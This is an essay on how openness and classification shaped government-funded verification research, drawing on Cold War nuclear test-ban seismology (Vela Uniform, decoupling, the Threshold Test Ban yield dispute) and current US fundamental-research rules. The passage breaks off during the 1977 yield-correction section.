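# Open publication and classification in government-funded verification research

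## What verification research is and what classification does to it

Verification research is the scientific and technical work behind checking that parties to an agreement are keeping it. It includes sensor design, the physics that links a signal to its cause, the statistics for deciding how much evidence is enough, and studies of how a party might cheat without being detected. Governments fund much of this work, and since 1945 they have allowed some of it to be published and kept some of it secret. Seismologists who worked on detecting nuclear explosions mostly published their results, while the engineers and analysts behind reconnaissance satellites worked in secret for decades. Governments now face the same choice between openness and secrecy for research on checking commitments about artificial intelligence.

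Monitoring means collecting and analysing signals, images or samples that show what another party is doing. Verification means judging, from monitoring and other evidence, whether that party is keeping an agreement. *Verification* (1985), which the physicist Allan Krass wrote for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides the process into six steps: gathering data (the only step Krass calls "monitoring"), processing them, analysing them, deciding whether an event is a violation, weighing how much the violation matters, and responding. Each step requires more professional judgement and is more politically sensitive than the one before. Krass thinks people can agree fairly easily on what the evidence shows, but much less easily on what it means.

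### Counting launchers

Krass gives a simple example in SIPRI's *The politics of verification*, the third chapter of the same book. Two states agree that each may keep a fixed number of mobile missile launchers, which move among a much larger number of shelters. From time to time, the owner opens some shelters, chosen at random, so that the other side can look inside by satellite.

Suppose, for illustration, that an owner with 1,000 shelters is permitted 100 launchers and opens 50 of the shelters to satellite view. The satellite would detect five launchers on average if the owner is honest, and seven or eight if the owner is hiding 50 extra ones. A count of six hardly favours either possibility, because the chance of exactly six is about 16 per cent with 100 launchers and about 14 per cent with 150. Officials can therefore keep whatever view of the owner they held beforehand. Krass uses the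 example to show that the same observations can "confirm" compliance or cheating, depending on which one the observer set out to test. Opening 500 shelters would settle the matter, since the expected counts would then be 50 and 75.

The satellite images are the raw data. The method includes the resolution of the camera, the signs an interpreter uses to tell a launcher from a decoy, and the statistical rule for calling a count suspicious. The conclusion is whether the owner is keeping the agreement. A government can hide any of these while releasing the others, and Krass's Cold War examples cover several combinations.

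General Bernard Rogers, who commanded NATO's forces in Europe, told reporters that overhead photographs showed acres of Warsaw Pact river-crossing equipment intended for an attack to the west. He said he wished he could show them the photographs. Krass asks how anyone could tell from a picture of bridging equipment which way it would travel. Because the photographs were secret, nobody without access to them could usefully ask that question.

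US officials did the reverse over El Salvador when they showed selected journalists infra-red and low-light films that supposedly recorded arms shipments from Nicaragua. One journalist could make out only "fuzzy white objects", and a voice-over told him what they were. Embassy officials conceded that their case rested on the films together with other evidence, some of it sensitive. The journalists saw the data but did not have the means to interpret them or the supporting evidence.

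Governments can also keep their conclusions secret. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed suspected violations of their missile agreements in a joint commission, and its proceedings were confidential until the Carter administration released a summary. A government that detects a violation may also say nothing, because a complaint would reveal how it knew.

Releasing data does little good unless somebody outside the agency can interpret them. Even President Kennedy could not interpret the first photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba himself in October 1962. His adviser McGeorge Bundy recalled that the experts' conviction persuaded him, and that he might well have doubted the story had he not learned to trust them. A legislator or a foreign government is in a worse position, because the experts usually work for somebody else.

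### How a result becomes open or closed

The strongest US control is classification, which legally restricts information to people who have a security clearance and need to know it. Officials with the authority to classify mark information Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, according to the damage they expect from disclosure. A clearance is the government's finding, usually after a background investigation, that it can trust a person with information up to a given level. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the person needs it for official work. This second condition may matter more to a research community than the first, because two cleared specialists in separate programmes may be unable to compare results. Under the Atomic Energy Act, however, information on the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it is created, without an official having to decide.

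Controlled unclassified information is material that is not classified but that agencies must protect under a law, regulation or government-wide policy. A reader needs a lawful government purpose but not a clearance, and this restriction is enough to keep a technical report out of a journal.

Prepublication review applies to people more than to documents. Many people who gain access to intelligence material sign an agreement to submit related manuscripts to the government before showing them to anyone else, and this duty commonly continues after they leave the job. An academic who accepts such access gets better evidence but loses some freedom to write about it.

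Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. If a researcher in the United States teaches a controlled technique to a foreign student, the law may treat the lesson as a "deemed export" and require a licence. *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, a 2026 article by lawyers published by Mondaq, describes a large exemption from the rules for technology with both civil and military uses. The rules do not cover technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Researchers lose the exemption if they accept restrictions on publication for security or proprietary reasons.

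Because of that condition, a contract clause can restrict research that nobody has classified. If a university agrees to get a sponsor's approval before releasing anything, it may lose the exemption and then need a licence before a foreign doctoral student can join the project. The Defense Department has acknowledged the issue in a memorandum on "Contracted Fundamental Research", sent to the officials who run the military services' purchasing. The memorandum restated that such results should circulate freely, according to the Association of American Universities' *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. The department probably sent this reminder because some purchasing officials had been restricting results.

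### The 1985 rule on fundamental research

The memorandum restates National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which the Reagan administration issued in September 1985. The directive followed a long argument over whether Soviet bloc intelligence services were collecting American university science. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), found that a good deal of US technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open publication had contributed little to the loss.

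The government did not accept the implication at first. In December 1982, the White House ordered a review, in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), to produce a policy for protecting "sensitive, but unclassified" scientific information. Such a policy would have created a middle tier between open and secret. Nearly three years later, the White House's directive *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985) rejected this middle tier for fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

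Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control over federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories, the means of control is classification. Each agency must decide whether to classify the work before it awards a grant or contract, and must review its awards periodically. It may not restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified research, except where a statute provides otherwise. The Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (1985) called the directive a milestone, but noted that its value would depend on how it worked in practice.

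The rule's limits matter as much to verification research as the rule itself. It protects results but gives nobody a right to the government's data. A university seismologist may publish a new way to estimate the size of an explosion and still have no access to the records from the government's own stations. The rule also does not stop an agency from classifying a whole subject before making any award, or from classifying a project partway through. It also has a wide exception for statutes. The Council on Governmental Relations, an association of research universities, pointed out in 2001 that nobody had revoked NSDD-189, but that Congress had moved all satellites, including research satellites and related data, to a different set of export controls, which reduced what the directive protected.

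NSDD-189 is still in force. The Defense Department, now called the Department of War, uses the directive's definition of fundamental research in its *Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2026), a guide for officials who screen proposals. The newer rules control partners more than publications. The department may not fund a university for fundamental research in collaboration with institutions, many of them Chinese, that appear on a set of US government lists, or with their employees. Officials also look back five years. If a scientist's co-author on a journal article belongs to a listed institution, the project needs measures to reduce the risk, although co-authorship alone is not a reason to refuse funding. The changes took effect within 60 days of 9 March 2026, according to Northwestern University's *Department of War Issues Updated Risk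 Matrix for Fundamental Research* (2026). The department has separately told certain universities to audit their foreign collaborations, end the problematic ones and report by 31 August 2026.

These measures don't change the text of the 1985 rule, and there are decent arguments for them. Lawyers writing in Mondaq describe congressional reports of US-funded know-how reaching the Chinese military through joint institutes and talent programmes. But the measures create a particular problem for verification. A method for checking an agreement is more useful if scientists on the other side have tried it and found that it works. The department's countries of concern are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, so the people whose agreement matters most can be hard to work with even when the research is openly published.

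### What secrecy might do, and how one could tell

Secrecy may weaken an expert community by cutting it off from data, critics and recruits, but it may also protect the monitoring without which experts would have nothing to study. Krass accepts both points. He writes that some secrecy is "both necessary and desirable" because governments have to protect their sources, and because a state has an extra reason not to cheat if it does not know how well its rival can monitor it. But he also considers secrecy a serious obstacle to public confidence in verification and to its effective operation.

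People with full access to classified information have disagreed about the balance between openness and secrecy. General David Jones, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that public discussion of verification had already gone too far and could endanger intelligence systems. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, called it an old myth that everything should be secret. Paul Warnke, who negotiated for the United States in the second round of strategic arms talks, suspected that US monitoring was better than the Soviets believed, so disclosing more about it would deter cheating more than secrecy did. Krass sides with Colby, but he was writing soon after a bitter political fight over one set of treaties, so his judgement needs testing on other cases. Three outcomes allow such a test.

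The size of a field is the number of people, institutions and papers in it. Counting authors, university groups and journal articles works for open research, but it misses people in secret research who publish nothing, and there may be a great many of them. Krass estimated that interpreting US satellite photographs alone required hundreds, possibly thousands, of trained specialists. The size of closed programmes therefore has to be estimated from staff numbers, budgets and histories released later. Secrecy might leave the total number of experts unchanged but reduce the number who could check a government's claim in public to almost zero.

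An expert is independent if they can obtain data, funding and a hearing without the agency's consent. Government funding does not rule this out. The Pentagon, for example, paid for the openly published seismology research of its Vela Uniform programme. The best evidence of independence comes from public disagreements, where one can ask where the expert's data came from, who paid, whether a legislature or the press listened, and whether the expert kept access after contradicting the agency. The US Senate of the early 1980s did badly by these standards because, as Krass observes, it had no alternative authoritative source with which to challenge an administration's claim that a treaty was verifiable. Experts inside government could also lack independence. Krass quotes a former National Security Council staff member who said that his task during the first strategic arms talks was to make projections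 of Soviet submarine production match what the White House wanted.

An institution's interests also shape findings that nobody has falsified. The Livermore laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons and wanted to go on testing them, published the most cautious of the seismological assessments then available on whether the United States could verify a test ban. Krass does not accuse its scientists of dishonesty. Where the margins of error are wide, an honest analyst has to choose between a hopeful and a conservative reading, and the employer's interests can influence that choice.

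A finding is credible if opponents, legislators and foreign governments accept it. Their acceptance or doubt shows in hearings, votes, diplomatic replies and the behaviour of allies. When the Reagan administration charged the Soviet Union with treaty violations in 1984, Assistant Secretary of Defense Richard Perle admitted that other NATO members "don't take these violations as seriously as we do". Those governments had good reason to fear Soviet cheating, so their reaction is some evidence that the charges lacked credibility, although they may have accepted the facts and differed over their importance.

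Votes are weaker evidence, because politicians who dislike an agreement often say that nobody could verify it, which sounds better than saying they do not want it. The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions had pages of detailed verification provisions, yet the Senate had still not ratified it when Krass wrote. He thought that the United States had lost public confidence in verification much more because its leaders had stopped agreeing about arms control than because of doubts about the technology. A finding can therefore fail politically even in a fully open field. It can also be accepted and wrong, so its accuracy needs a separate check wherever later evidence allows one.

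## Vela Uniform: openly published seismology paid for by the Pentagon

In July 1958, scientists from eight countries met in Geneva at the Conference of Experts to work out whether a ban on nuclear testing could be policed. They had recordings from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier, which the United States had fired in Nevada the previous September with a yield of 1.7 kilotons, the energy of 1,700 tons of TNT. They expected little trouble detecting tests in the air or the sea, which produce sound, radio waves or radioactive debris that distant instruments can pick up. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, and the world's seismologists had spent their careers studying earthquakes.

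The fastest of these waves is the P-wave, a pulse of compression that travels through the Earth's interior much as sound travels through air. The experts accepted one way to use it to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outwards on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every station. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the ground should first move down at some stations. The method needs many stations around the event, each recording the start of the P-wave clearly above the background noise. The size of the network therefore depended on the smallest explosion it had to detect.

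The American physicists Richard Latter and Harold Brown calculated that identifying 90 per cent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation wanted 100 to 110 control posts. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 posts with about ten seismographs each. He thought they would identify 90 per cent of events at five kilotons, and the conference recommended a system similar to his.

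Nobody had much evidence for any of these figures. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, gives an example. The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the weapons programme, first announced that Rainier had not been detected more than 400 kilometres away. Scientists who knew better protested, and the AEC raised the distance to 3,700 kilometres because of a recording from Alaska. But that recording contains many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours, so a seismologist who did not already know when to look could hardly have picked out Rainier.

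In October 1958 the United States carried out more underground nuclear tests, two of which gave seismic data good enough to check the Geneva estimates. The following January, its negotiators told the Soviet side that the recommended system would reach 90 per cent only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, then told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero. Richards and Zavales trace the error to several separate estimates, each of which made monitoring look harder than it was.

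| Quantity | Romney, about 1959 | Later value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, worldwide, per year | about 20,000 | about 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude that a network like Penney's could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Yield of a Nevada explosion of magnitude 4.75 | about 19 kilotons | about 10 kilotons |

Soviet scientists attacked the new American figures at a second technical meeting in Geneva, in November and December 1959. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998), used the verbatim records to reconstruct the argument. Both delegations worked from the same few explosions. For the largest, Blanca, the Americans averaged all the readings and got a magnitude of 4.8. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko threw out the readings from two Californian stations that looked too low. He also dropped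 everything recorded between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometres away, a range in which the structure of the upper mantle weakens the waves, and the Soviet average came to 5.1. The two sides then fitted different lines relating magnitude M to yield Y in kilotons:

- United States: M = 3.65 + log Y
- Soviet Union: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

A one-kiloton explosion has magnitude 3.65 on the American line and 4.2 on the Soviet one. Because small earthquakes are much more common than large ones, the Americans counted 25,000 a year at least that strong, while the Soviets counted 3,000. The relation that one seismologist published in 1981 for Nevada explosions in wet tuff, a soft volcanic rock, gives 3.92, almost exactly halfway between the two, though the comparison may mean little because the magnitude scales were themselves in dispute.

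Barth found that a scientist's nationality completely predicted his position at the meeting, although the Americans disagreed among themselves about whether to have a test ban at all. He found no sign that either side was arguing in bad faith. Sharing the recordings did not produce agreement, probably because there were too few to rule out either side's position. Fewer than 30 of the stations that had recorded the two useful explosions had instruments calibrated well enough to measure magnitude.

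### The Berkner Panel and the start of Vela

By then Washington had decided to pay for better evidence. James Killian, President Eisenhower's science adviser, had appointed a Panel on Seismic Improvement under the physicist Lloyd Berkner, and it reported in March 1959. Its recommendations included putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten. Adding their recordings together would strengthen the signal while much of the random noise cancelled. If the noise at each instrument is independent, ten times as many instruments improve the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of about three. The panel also thought that unmanned stations 170 kilometres apart in earthquake regions could identify 98 per cent of one-kiloton events.

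The panel's larger proposal was to fund seismology as a science. It outlined annual budgets of about $18 million, plus $12 million a year for two years of experimental explosions, and asked for modern instruments at 100 to 200 of the world's existing stations. Until then, American seismology had received about $0.7 million a year in national support. Only a few dozen institutions worldwide practised seismology, and they mostly did not share their paper records.

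The Defense Department started the programme on 2 September 1959 and gave it to the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), its new office for long-range research. Vela covered work on detecting explosions in several environments, and Vela Uniform was the underground part. The National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) lists its aims as detecting smaller events, telling explosions from earthquakes, and developing techniques for inspecting suspicious sites, which included locating events more accurately.

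ARPA left most of this work unclassified, probably for practical reasons. Most of the people who could do it were academics, and a classified programme would have needed security clearances for a large part of a small profession before it could begin. Secrecy would also have hampered the programme's main instrument, the World-Wide Standard Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey, a civilian agency, built the network, which soon had about 125 stations recording in the same format, most of them outside the United States. A foreign observatory could host a station as ordinary scientific equipment but would have found it much harder to host a secret American sensor. The findings also had to convince people who did not trust the Pentagon, including Soviet scientists, who were to do joint research with the Americans under an agreement their governments reached in early 1960.

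The nuclear explosions in the plan were harder to open to outsiders. ARPA wanted to fire small nuclear devices to calibrate the instruments. The Soviet government objected that the United States could use them to develop weapons. The objection had some basis, because the Defense Department planned to add equipment for studying weapons effects. In March 1961 the Kennedy administration said it would seek legislation to let Soviet representatives examine the inside of the devices. This would have required an exception to the strictest secrecy rule in American law, which covers weapon design. The two sides never agreed on safeguards, and the United States postponed the nuclear explosions and went ahead with chemical ones.

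### Open stations and closed stations

The United States was monitoring foreign nuclear tests well before Vela. *Silencing the Bomb*, Lizon's review of the seismologist Lynn Sykes's book of the same name, dates the start of this monitoring to 1947, with a classified programme called "Long-Range Detection". The Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC) later ran the resulting network, which Richelson's *The Vela Incident* calls the US Atomic Energy Detection System. Vela did not replace this network. According to the National Academies, the United States deployed both unclassified and classified recording systems on the Berkner Panel's advice.

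University seismologists therefore had the worldwide network's records, their own instruments and ARPA contracts, and they were free to publish. AFTAC had additional stations and sent its reports on Soviet tests to officials. The public learned of a Soviet test if the AEC chose to announce it.

In 1963 James Brune and two colleagues published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions in the *Journal of Geophysical Research*. Most of the earthquakes had produced surface waves, which spread along the ground, five to ten times larger than the largest from explosions of comparable strength. This difference, reported in an open journal, became the most useful way of telling explosions from earthquakes. A seismologist measures the body-wave magnitude (mb), from waves that have travelled through the Earth's interior, and the surface-wave magnitude (Ms), then checks whether Ms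 is too low for an earthquake with that mb. An American test in the Aleutian Islands had an Ms of 3.9, whereas an earthquake with the same mb would have had about 6.1.

Robert Liebermann and Paul Pomeroy then applied the method to two events in southern Algeria and showed in *Science* in 1967 that both were underground nuclear explosions. Academics could thus identify another country's nuclear tests in print. They did not need the first-motion method, which the Geneva experts had relied on but Vela research found very unreliable, because noise often hides which way the ground moves first.

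The first Soviet underground test, in Kazakhstan on 11 October 1961, went largely unnoticed even though open stations recorded it. Six stations of the new worldwide network picked it up, as did one in Sweden, and a report for the Swedish defence research establishment apparently identified it the following year. When the AEC announced another Soviet underground explosion in February 1962, the press assumed it was the first. Supporters of a test ban praised the speed of the detection. Richards and Zavales doubt that any of them knew about the October test, which did not appear widely in lists of Soviet tests until the 1980s. The university scientists' network was new, and they had no duty to watch it every day, whereas AFTAC's whole job was to watch for tests.

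People moved between the two halves fairly easily. Romney worked for the Air Force, advised negotiators, published his earthquake estimates in an academic journal and became a leading figure in Vela's detection systems. Frank Press ran Caltech's Seismological Laboratory, helped set up the worldwide network and was the only seismologist in the US delegation to Moscow in 1963. John DeNoyer left a teaching post at the University of Michigan for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon, and then managed Vela work at ARPA. He favoured a test ban throughout, according to the summary of the American Institute of Physics' *Oral history interview with John M. DeNoyer* (1998).

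University researchers could not read AFTAC's reports, although AFTAC could read every journal article. Even research on American explosions was sometimes published late. In 1971 two researchers at Teledyne Geotech, a contractor, found that comparing surface-wave magnitude (Ms) with body-wave magnitude (mb) reliably separated Nevada explosions from Nevada earthquakes below mb 4, with no sign that the two groups merged at smaller sizes. The finding strengthened the case for a comprehensive test ban, but it was not released for several years.

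The Soviet Union hurt itself by keeping its data secret. In March 1960 its engineers fired 660 tons of chemical explosive in a chamber in Kirgizia, and Soviet scientists told the Americans that the waves matched those of five kilotons fired under Rainier's conditions. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, refused to believe it because the Russians "have not given any confirmatory details". The claim was right, because explosions in some regions send out much stronger waves than explosions of equal yield in others, and Richards and Zavales would expect both explosions to have a magnitude of about 4.5. American scientists discovered this regional difference in December 1961, when a three-kiloton shot in New Mexico salt produced larger signals than a five-kiloton shot had in Nevada. It also led to the long argument over Soviet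 yields that began in the 1970s. If the Soviet Union had released its recordings in 1960, Western seismologists might have started studying the difference almost two years earlier.

### What the money did to seismology

According to Barth, government funding for seismology rose more than 30-fold in the early 1960s. The National Research Council's total is broadly consistent with that, at $202 million spent on seismology before 1970, or roughly $20 million a year, compared with $0.7 million a year before Vela. Large sums went into building and operating arrays, so the number of working scientists cannot have grown in proportion. Universities received about $6 million a year from ARPA in the period up to 1983, which, without adjusting for inflation, is over eight times what the whole field in the United States had received annually before Vela.

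The worldwide network may have done as much as the grants to widen the field. Its stations used identical instruments and anyone could order copies of the records, so a researcher no longer had to belong to an observatory with a good archive. The records gave important support to the theory of plate tectonics, which transformed the Earth sciences in the same decade. Bryan Isacks, a seismologist at Columbia's Lamont observatory, discussed Vela's influence on his career and his contributions to plate tectonics in a 1998 interview for the American Institute of Physics.

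Relying on one funder exposed seismology to budget swings too large to be explained by changes in the scientific interest of earthquakes. ARPA's budget for seismic research and array development fell from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979, then more than doubled by 1982.

Pentagon funding also influenced what seismologists studied. Barth describes the result as "a major academic-industrial-military endeavor" in place of a small academic discipline. The 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, and it provided for no monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union. The Joint Chiefs of Staff made better American monitoring one of their four conditions for supporting the treaty. The Pentagon needed to follow the Soviet weapons programme from thousands of kilometres away, so seismologists studied long-distance waves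 intensively, especially to estimate yields.

Vela Uniform scientists neglected regional waves, which travel through the Earth's outer layers and are strongest within about 1,000 kilometres. These waves matter most for a comprehensive test ban, because a cheater would choose a small explosion and stations would have to be close by to detect it. Richards and Zavales write that scientists returned to regional waves when a comprehensive ban, with stations inside the countries concerned, again became a serious prospect.

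Don Leet, a Harvard seismologist who specialised in quarry blasting, noticed that nuclear explosions often produced a strong P-wave without the slower, shearing S-wave that normally dominates an earthquake record. He published this "lonesome P" test in *Scientific American* in 1962. It failed as a general rule because many explosion records contain S-waves, and it became a useful method only in the 1990s, through careful measurement of regional waves. Better instruments and computers must explain part of this roughly 30-year delay, but a sponsor preparing for a comprehensive ban would have had a stronger reason to fund the work earlier.

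Leet's case also bears on another kind of independence, the freedom to contradict the sponsor. In March 1962 he publicly challenged a Vela report and the official position that seismographs could not detect tests reliably enough. The Harvard Crimson's *Leet Challenges US Stand on Nuclear* reports him saying that the American claims at the 1959 talks rested on "supposed seismological data". His own method was unreliable, but he was closer than the officials to the truth about seismographs' general ability to detect tests. Colleagues could establish both points because the data were open.

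Researchers did not have to support the government's position on a test ban to receive Vela money either. DeNoyer managed part of the programme while favouring a treaty. Charles Archambeau, a Caltech-trained seismologist, discussed both Vela's effect on his career and his advocacy of a ban in the American Institute of Physics' *Charles Archambeau* (1998). Richards's paper listing the errors of the government's witnesses acknowledges more than three decades of support from ARPA, the Air Force and other agencies, though in criticising 1959 testimony in 1996 he took less risk than Leet did.

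So these scientists could publish and disagree, but they had much less say over which questions were funded. They also had limited influence on the decision that mattered most. Congress took its estimates of American monitoring capability largely from witnesses connected with the official effort, and Richards and Zavales find that those estimates were often too low. By their account, the capability had reached the level the United States wanted in 1963 by the late 1960s. By then, the treaty had been in force for several years without banning underground tests.

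### Decoupling

The most damaging argument against monitoring a ban on underground tests also appeared in the open literature. In 1958 Edward Teller, the physicist who led the scientific opposition to a test ban, suggested that RAND study how to hide an explosion. Albert Latter and three colleagues reported in March 1959 that a large underground cavity would hide one, an effect they called decoupling.

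A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes and permanently displaces the rock for a considerable distance around it when it explodes. Beyond that zone, the stress is low enough for the rock to behave elastically, springing back after the pulse passes. The seismic waves in effect start from the surface of the damaged zone. If the bomb explodes in a big enough cavity instead, the hot gas spreads out and its pressure falls before it can break the wall. The wall then moves outwards only slightly and elastically, so the waves are much weaker.

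If an explosion of energy W fills a cavity of volume V, the gas pressure is about p = (γ − 1)W/V, where γ is a property of the gas. For a spherical cavity of radius a in elastic rock of stiffness μ, the strength of the long-period waves is proportional to pa³/4μ. Since V is 4πa³/3, the radius cancels and this expression becomes 3(γ − 1)W/16πμ. Once the cavity is large enough to keep the rock elastic, making it larger does not weaken the waves further. Their strength is also proportional to the yield, as it roughly is for a packed explosion, so a cavity weakens the waves by about the same factor for large and small bombs.

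RAND put that ratio at up to 300. Barth points out that at a ratio of 300, a monitoring system would miss a 300-kiloton explosion, 20 times the Hiroshima yield, because it would look like a one-kiloton explosion.

The difficulty is making the cavity. Suppose salt 900 metres down stays elastic up to a pressure of ten megapascals, about half the pressure from the rock above, and γ is 1.2. A one-kiloton explosion then needs a cavity of about 84,000 cubic metres, or a sphere about 54 metres across. A ten-kiloton explosion needs one about 117 metres across. The tester also has to dig the cavity unnoticed and dispose of the salt.

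Latter and Hans Bethe, a physicist who strongly supported a test ban, presented the theory at the 1959 talks. Bethe recalled that the Soviet scientists seemed stunned, since the idea implied that Americans thought them capable of cheating on an enormous scale. One argued that a cavity would make no difference, and another that it might even strengthen the signal. Yevgeny Fedorov, who led the delegation, asked whether Latter had come to help end testing or to prevent a ban. Richards and Zavales report that the Soviet side eventually accepted the theory but saw no proof that it would work in practice. In Barth's account, they dismissed it as speculation. Their practical objection was stronger than their arguments about the signal.

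Experiments gradually lowered the estimate of how much a cavity could reduce an explosion's apparent yield. The Berkner Panel had already guessed that a cavity could probably cut it about tenfold, depending on the rock. British scientists set off small TNT charges in cavities in the summer of 1959 and found some support for the theory. Project Cowboy, a series of American chemical explosions in March 1960, also supported it but showed a reduction of less than 300-fold.

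A nuclear test took much longer. DeNoyer pushed for one, and the United States planned a set of packed and decoupled shots called Project Dribble. One cavity, for a shot of only 100 tons, was expected to take a year and cost $3.2 million. By 1965 the project had spent more than that and had not started building it. The experimenters instead used the cavity left by Salmon, a 5.3-kiloton nuclear explosion they had fired in a Mississippi salt dome in October 1964. In December 1966 they set off a 0.38-kiloton device, Sterling, inside it. Sterling's waves were about 70 times weaker than those of a packed explosion of the same yield would have been.

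Decoupling therefore worked, but less well than RAND had calculated. At a factor of 70, a ten-kiloton explosion would look like one of roughly 140 tons, which is still a serious problem for a comprehensive ban. But a 300-kiloton explosion would look like one of more than four kilotons, which was within the capability of the system the Geneva experts had recommended.

Publication mostly hurt supporters of a test ban. The Soviet delegation learned of the decoupling theory in 1959, and it appeared in a congressional volume in 1960 and in the *Journal of Geophysical Research* in 1961, years before the nuclear experiment. In March 1963 Romney still told Congress that decoupling could weaken signals 200-fold. Richards and Zavales think that doubts about seismology did much to prevent a comprehensive treaty that year, although the two governments also disagreed widely on how many on-site inspections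 to allow.

Publication also gave a potential cheater the idea. The Soviet delegation's surprise suggests that it may have been new to them, so publishing it carried some risk. The risk was probably small, because competent physicists could have worked out the theory themselves and the papers did not make the digging easier.

In return, open publication let people who disagreed about the treaty check the same claim. Bethe's support made it hard to dismiss decoupling as an invention of Teller's allies, and the tests that DeNoyer and others wanted showed how much too high the first estimate was. If RAND had kept the work classified, opponents of a ban could still have quoted the factor of 300 in closed hearings, but few of the seismologists able to question it would have heard them.

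## The dispute over the size of Soviet tests, 1974–1990

In July 1974, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Seismographs all over the world pick up an explosion of that size, and seismologists can easily tell it from an earthquake, but measuring its yield is harder. To check the treaty, each side had to tell a 150-kiloton test on the other's territory from one of 200 or 300 kilotons.

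The limit had little to do with seismology. Gregory van der Vink and Christopher Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification: Limiting the Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, relate that the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency recommended 75 kilotons and that Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger then raised the figure because Defense Secretary James Schlesinger insisted on at least 150. Stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of the three limits. Van der Vink and Paine both had a stake in the dispute that followed. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation that put seismographs in Kazakhstan, and van der Vink had directed a study of the subject for Congress. Their explanations of officials' motives need more caution than their reports of what officials said, which rest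 largely on hearing transcripts.

Both governments said they would observe the limit from 31 March 1976, although the US Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990. Ratifying the treaty would have improved the measurement of yields, because each side would then have had to reveal the yields of two tests in each geologically distinct testing area under the treaty's protocol. President Carter withdrew the treaty from the Senate because he wanted a complete ban instead, and the Reagan administration would not ratify it without better verification. For much of this time, officials gave poor measurement as a reason not to ratify. The two governments therefore did not exchange data until June 1988.

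### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate yield in two steps. They average the body-wave magnitude (mb) over many stations, then convert it to a yield Y in kilotons with a line fitted to explosions of known yield, as both delegations did at the 1959 talks:

mb = a + b log Y

The logarithm is to base 10. The slope b is the rise in magnitude for a tenfold rise in yield, and a is the magnitude on the line at one kiloton. a depends on the rock around the bomb and the rock that the waves cross on their way out. American scientists could fit the line to many explosions of known yield in Nevada, but to none at the Soviet test sites.

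Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give a Nevada formula for large explosions that works out as mb = 3.96 + 0.80 log Y. For the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in eastern Kazakhstan, the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal and his colleagues published mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y in 1992. Suppose that stations around the world record a Soviet test with a magnitude of 6.1:

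- Nevada formula: log Y = (6.1 − 3.96)/0.80 = 2.675, so Y is about 470 kilotons.
- Kazakhstan formula: log Y = (6.1 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.2, so Y is about 160 kilotons.

The first estimate is over three times the limit. The second is too close to the limit for anyone to call the test a violation on this evidence.

The difference comes from the upper mantle, the layer beneath the Earth's crust. The upper mantle under Nevada is unusually hot, and hot rock absorbs more energy from P-waves, especially those with a period of about a second, which seismologists use to measure mb. Eastern Kazakhstan is geologically quiet and the rock beneath it absorbs less, so an explosion of the same size there produces stronger waves at distant stations. By the two formulas above, a 150-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan. Seismologists called this difference the "bias" between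 the test sites.

American scientists had known since 1961 that the strength of seismic waves varied by region. In 1965 the United States fired an 80-kiloton device called Longshot on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula put its yield at 300 kilotons. In 1971 Jack Evernden and John Filson published evidence of the bias in the *Journal of Geophysical Research*. They had done the work inside the Defense Department, which cleared it for publication, but the government kept rejecting the conclusion and did not account for the bias in its official method.

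### The correction of 1977

In 1976, AFTAC, which used a classified network to report on Soviet tests to officials, began estimating yields well above the 150-kiloton limit. According to *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, the government first responded by no longer publishing its reports of Soviet yields. The Carter administration later protested privately to the Soviet government, which strongly denied breaking the limit.

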